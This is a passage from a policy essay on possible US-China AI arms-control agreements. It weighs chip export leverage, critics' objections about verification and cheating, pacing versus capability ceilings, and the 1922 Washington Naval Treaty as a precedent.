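The consequences would be serious because China can retaliate. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reports that Trump backed down from his 2025 trade war after massive and effective Chinese retaliation. Beijing had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the suspension was due to end in late November 2026. That month China's commerce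 ministry threatened countermeasures against new American chip rules.

Chips are probably the strongest American leverage, but that leverage is shrinking. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Trump had apparently received nothing from China for allowing chip sales, and that Beijing was determined to build its own supply anyway. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could buy. He thought Chinese chipmakers were still many years behind, so the United States still has some leverage. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between bargaining with the export controls, which would mean letting China have some chips, and enforcing them strictly.

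The plan's greatest weakness is that it becomes less effective as AI becomes more important, because a government that expects AI to decide its survival would accept a trade war.

### Objections from both capitals

The National Institute for Public Policy opposes AI arms control altogether. In a paper it published, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They also think China wants such treaties because it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and talent, and to advance as quickly as possible.

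The difference in legal systems is a serious problem because Chinese employees take a much greater risk than American employees if they report a violation to a court or a newspaper. But the claim that China would certainly cheat rests on its record in trade and on what Germany and the Soviet Union did under other treaties. Those precedents are a reason for suspicion, but they aren't evidence of what Beijing would do when cheating might also increase its own risk of losing control of AI. Even if Dodge and Hochberg are right, the United States could still sign the four agreements that would not reduce its military capability. Their argument is much stronger against a speed limit or a pause.

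Dodge and Hochberg's other main argument is that inspectors cannot count AI as they count missiles, because the same model can draft a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. According to a note in the article, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part containing this argument, which doesn't affect its merit. But inspectors can count chips, and Dodge and Hochberg's own plan depends on tracking chips well enough to keep them from China. They could reply that export controls cover only what the United States and its allies sell, whereas a treaty would also have to cover chips made secretly in China. However, they concede that smugglers already get around the controls, so their alternative has a verification problem too.

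The Trump administration seems willing to accept agreements only if they don't slow AI development or reduce American capabilities. Bessent says that the United States "must stay ahead" and that its best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. Frudd reports that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but not ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Bessent also said that requiring a human in major military operations had nothing to do with competition.

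A lead helps with cyber defence, but it does not protect a country from losing control of its own AI. Some slowdowns would also preserve the lead. If both countries kept to half the present pace, China would take 14 months to close a seven-month American lead, and American engineers would have twice as long to turn a new model into military capability before China had an equivalent.

For the same reason, the Chinese charge that pacing preserves American dominance is largely correct about a uniform speed limit. The charge is even more persuasive when Washington tightens chip controls while talking about cooperation, as it did in the week of the November summit. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts that when its columnist mentioned American-Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet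 Union".

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows what can happen when a state resents its place in an agreement. Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one, but its navy came to see the ratio as humiliating. In 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

A common ceiling would be better for China than a common speed limit. If neither country could build models more capable than the best existing American ones, American companies would have to stop advancing immediately, while Chinese companies could continue openly until they caught up. China would no longer be agreeing to stay behind permanently, but the United States would lose the lead that now gives it time to respond if China cheats.
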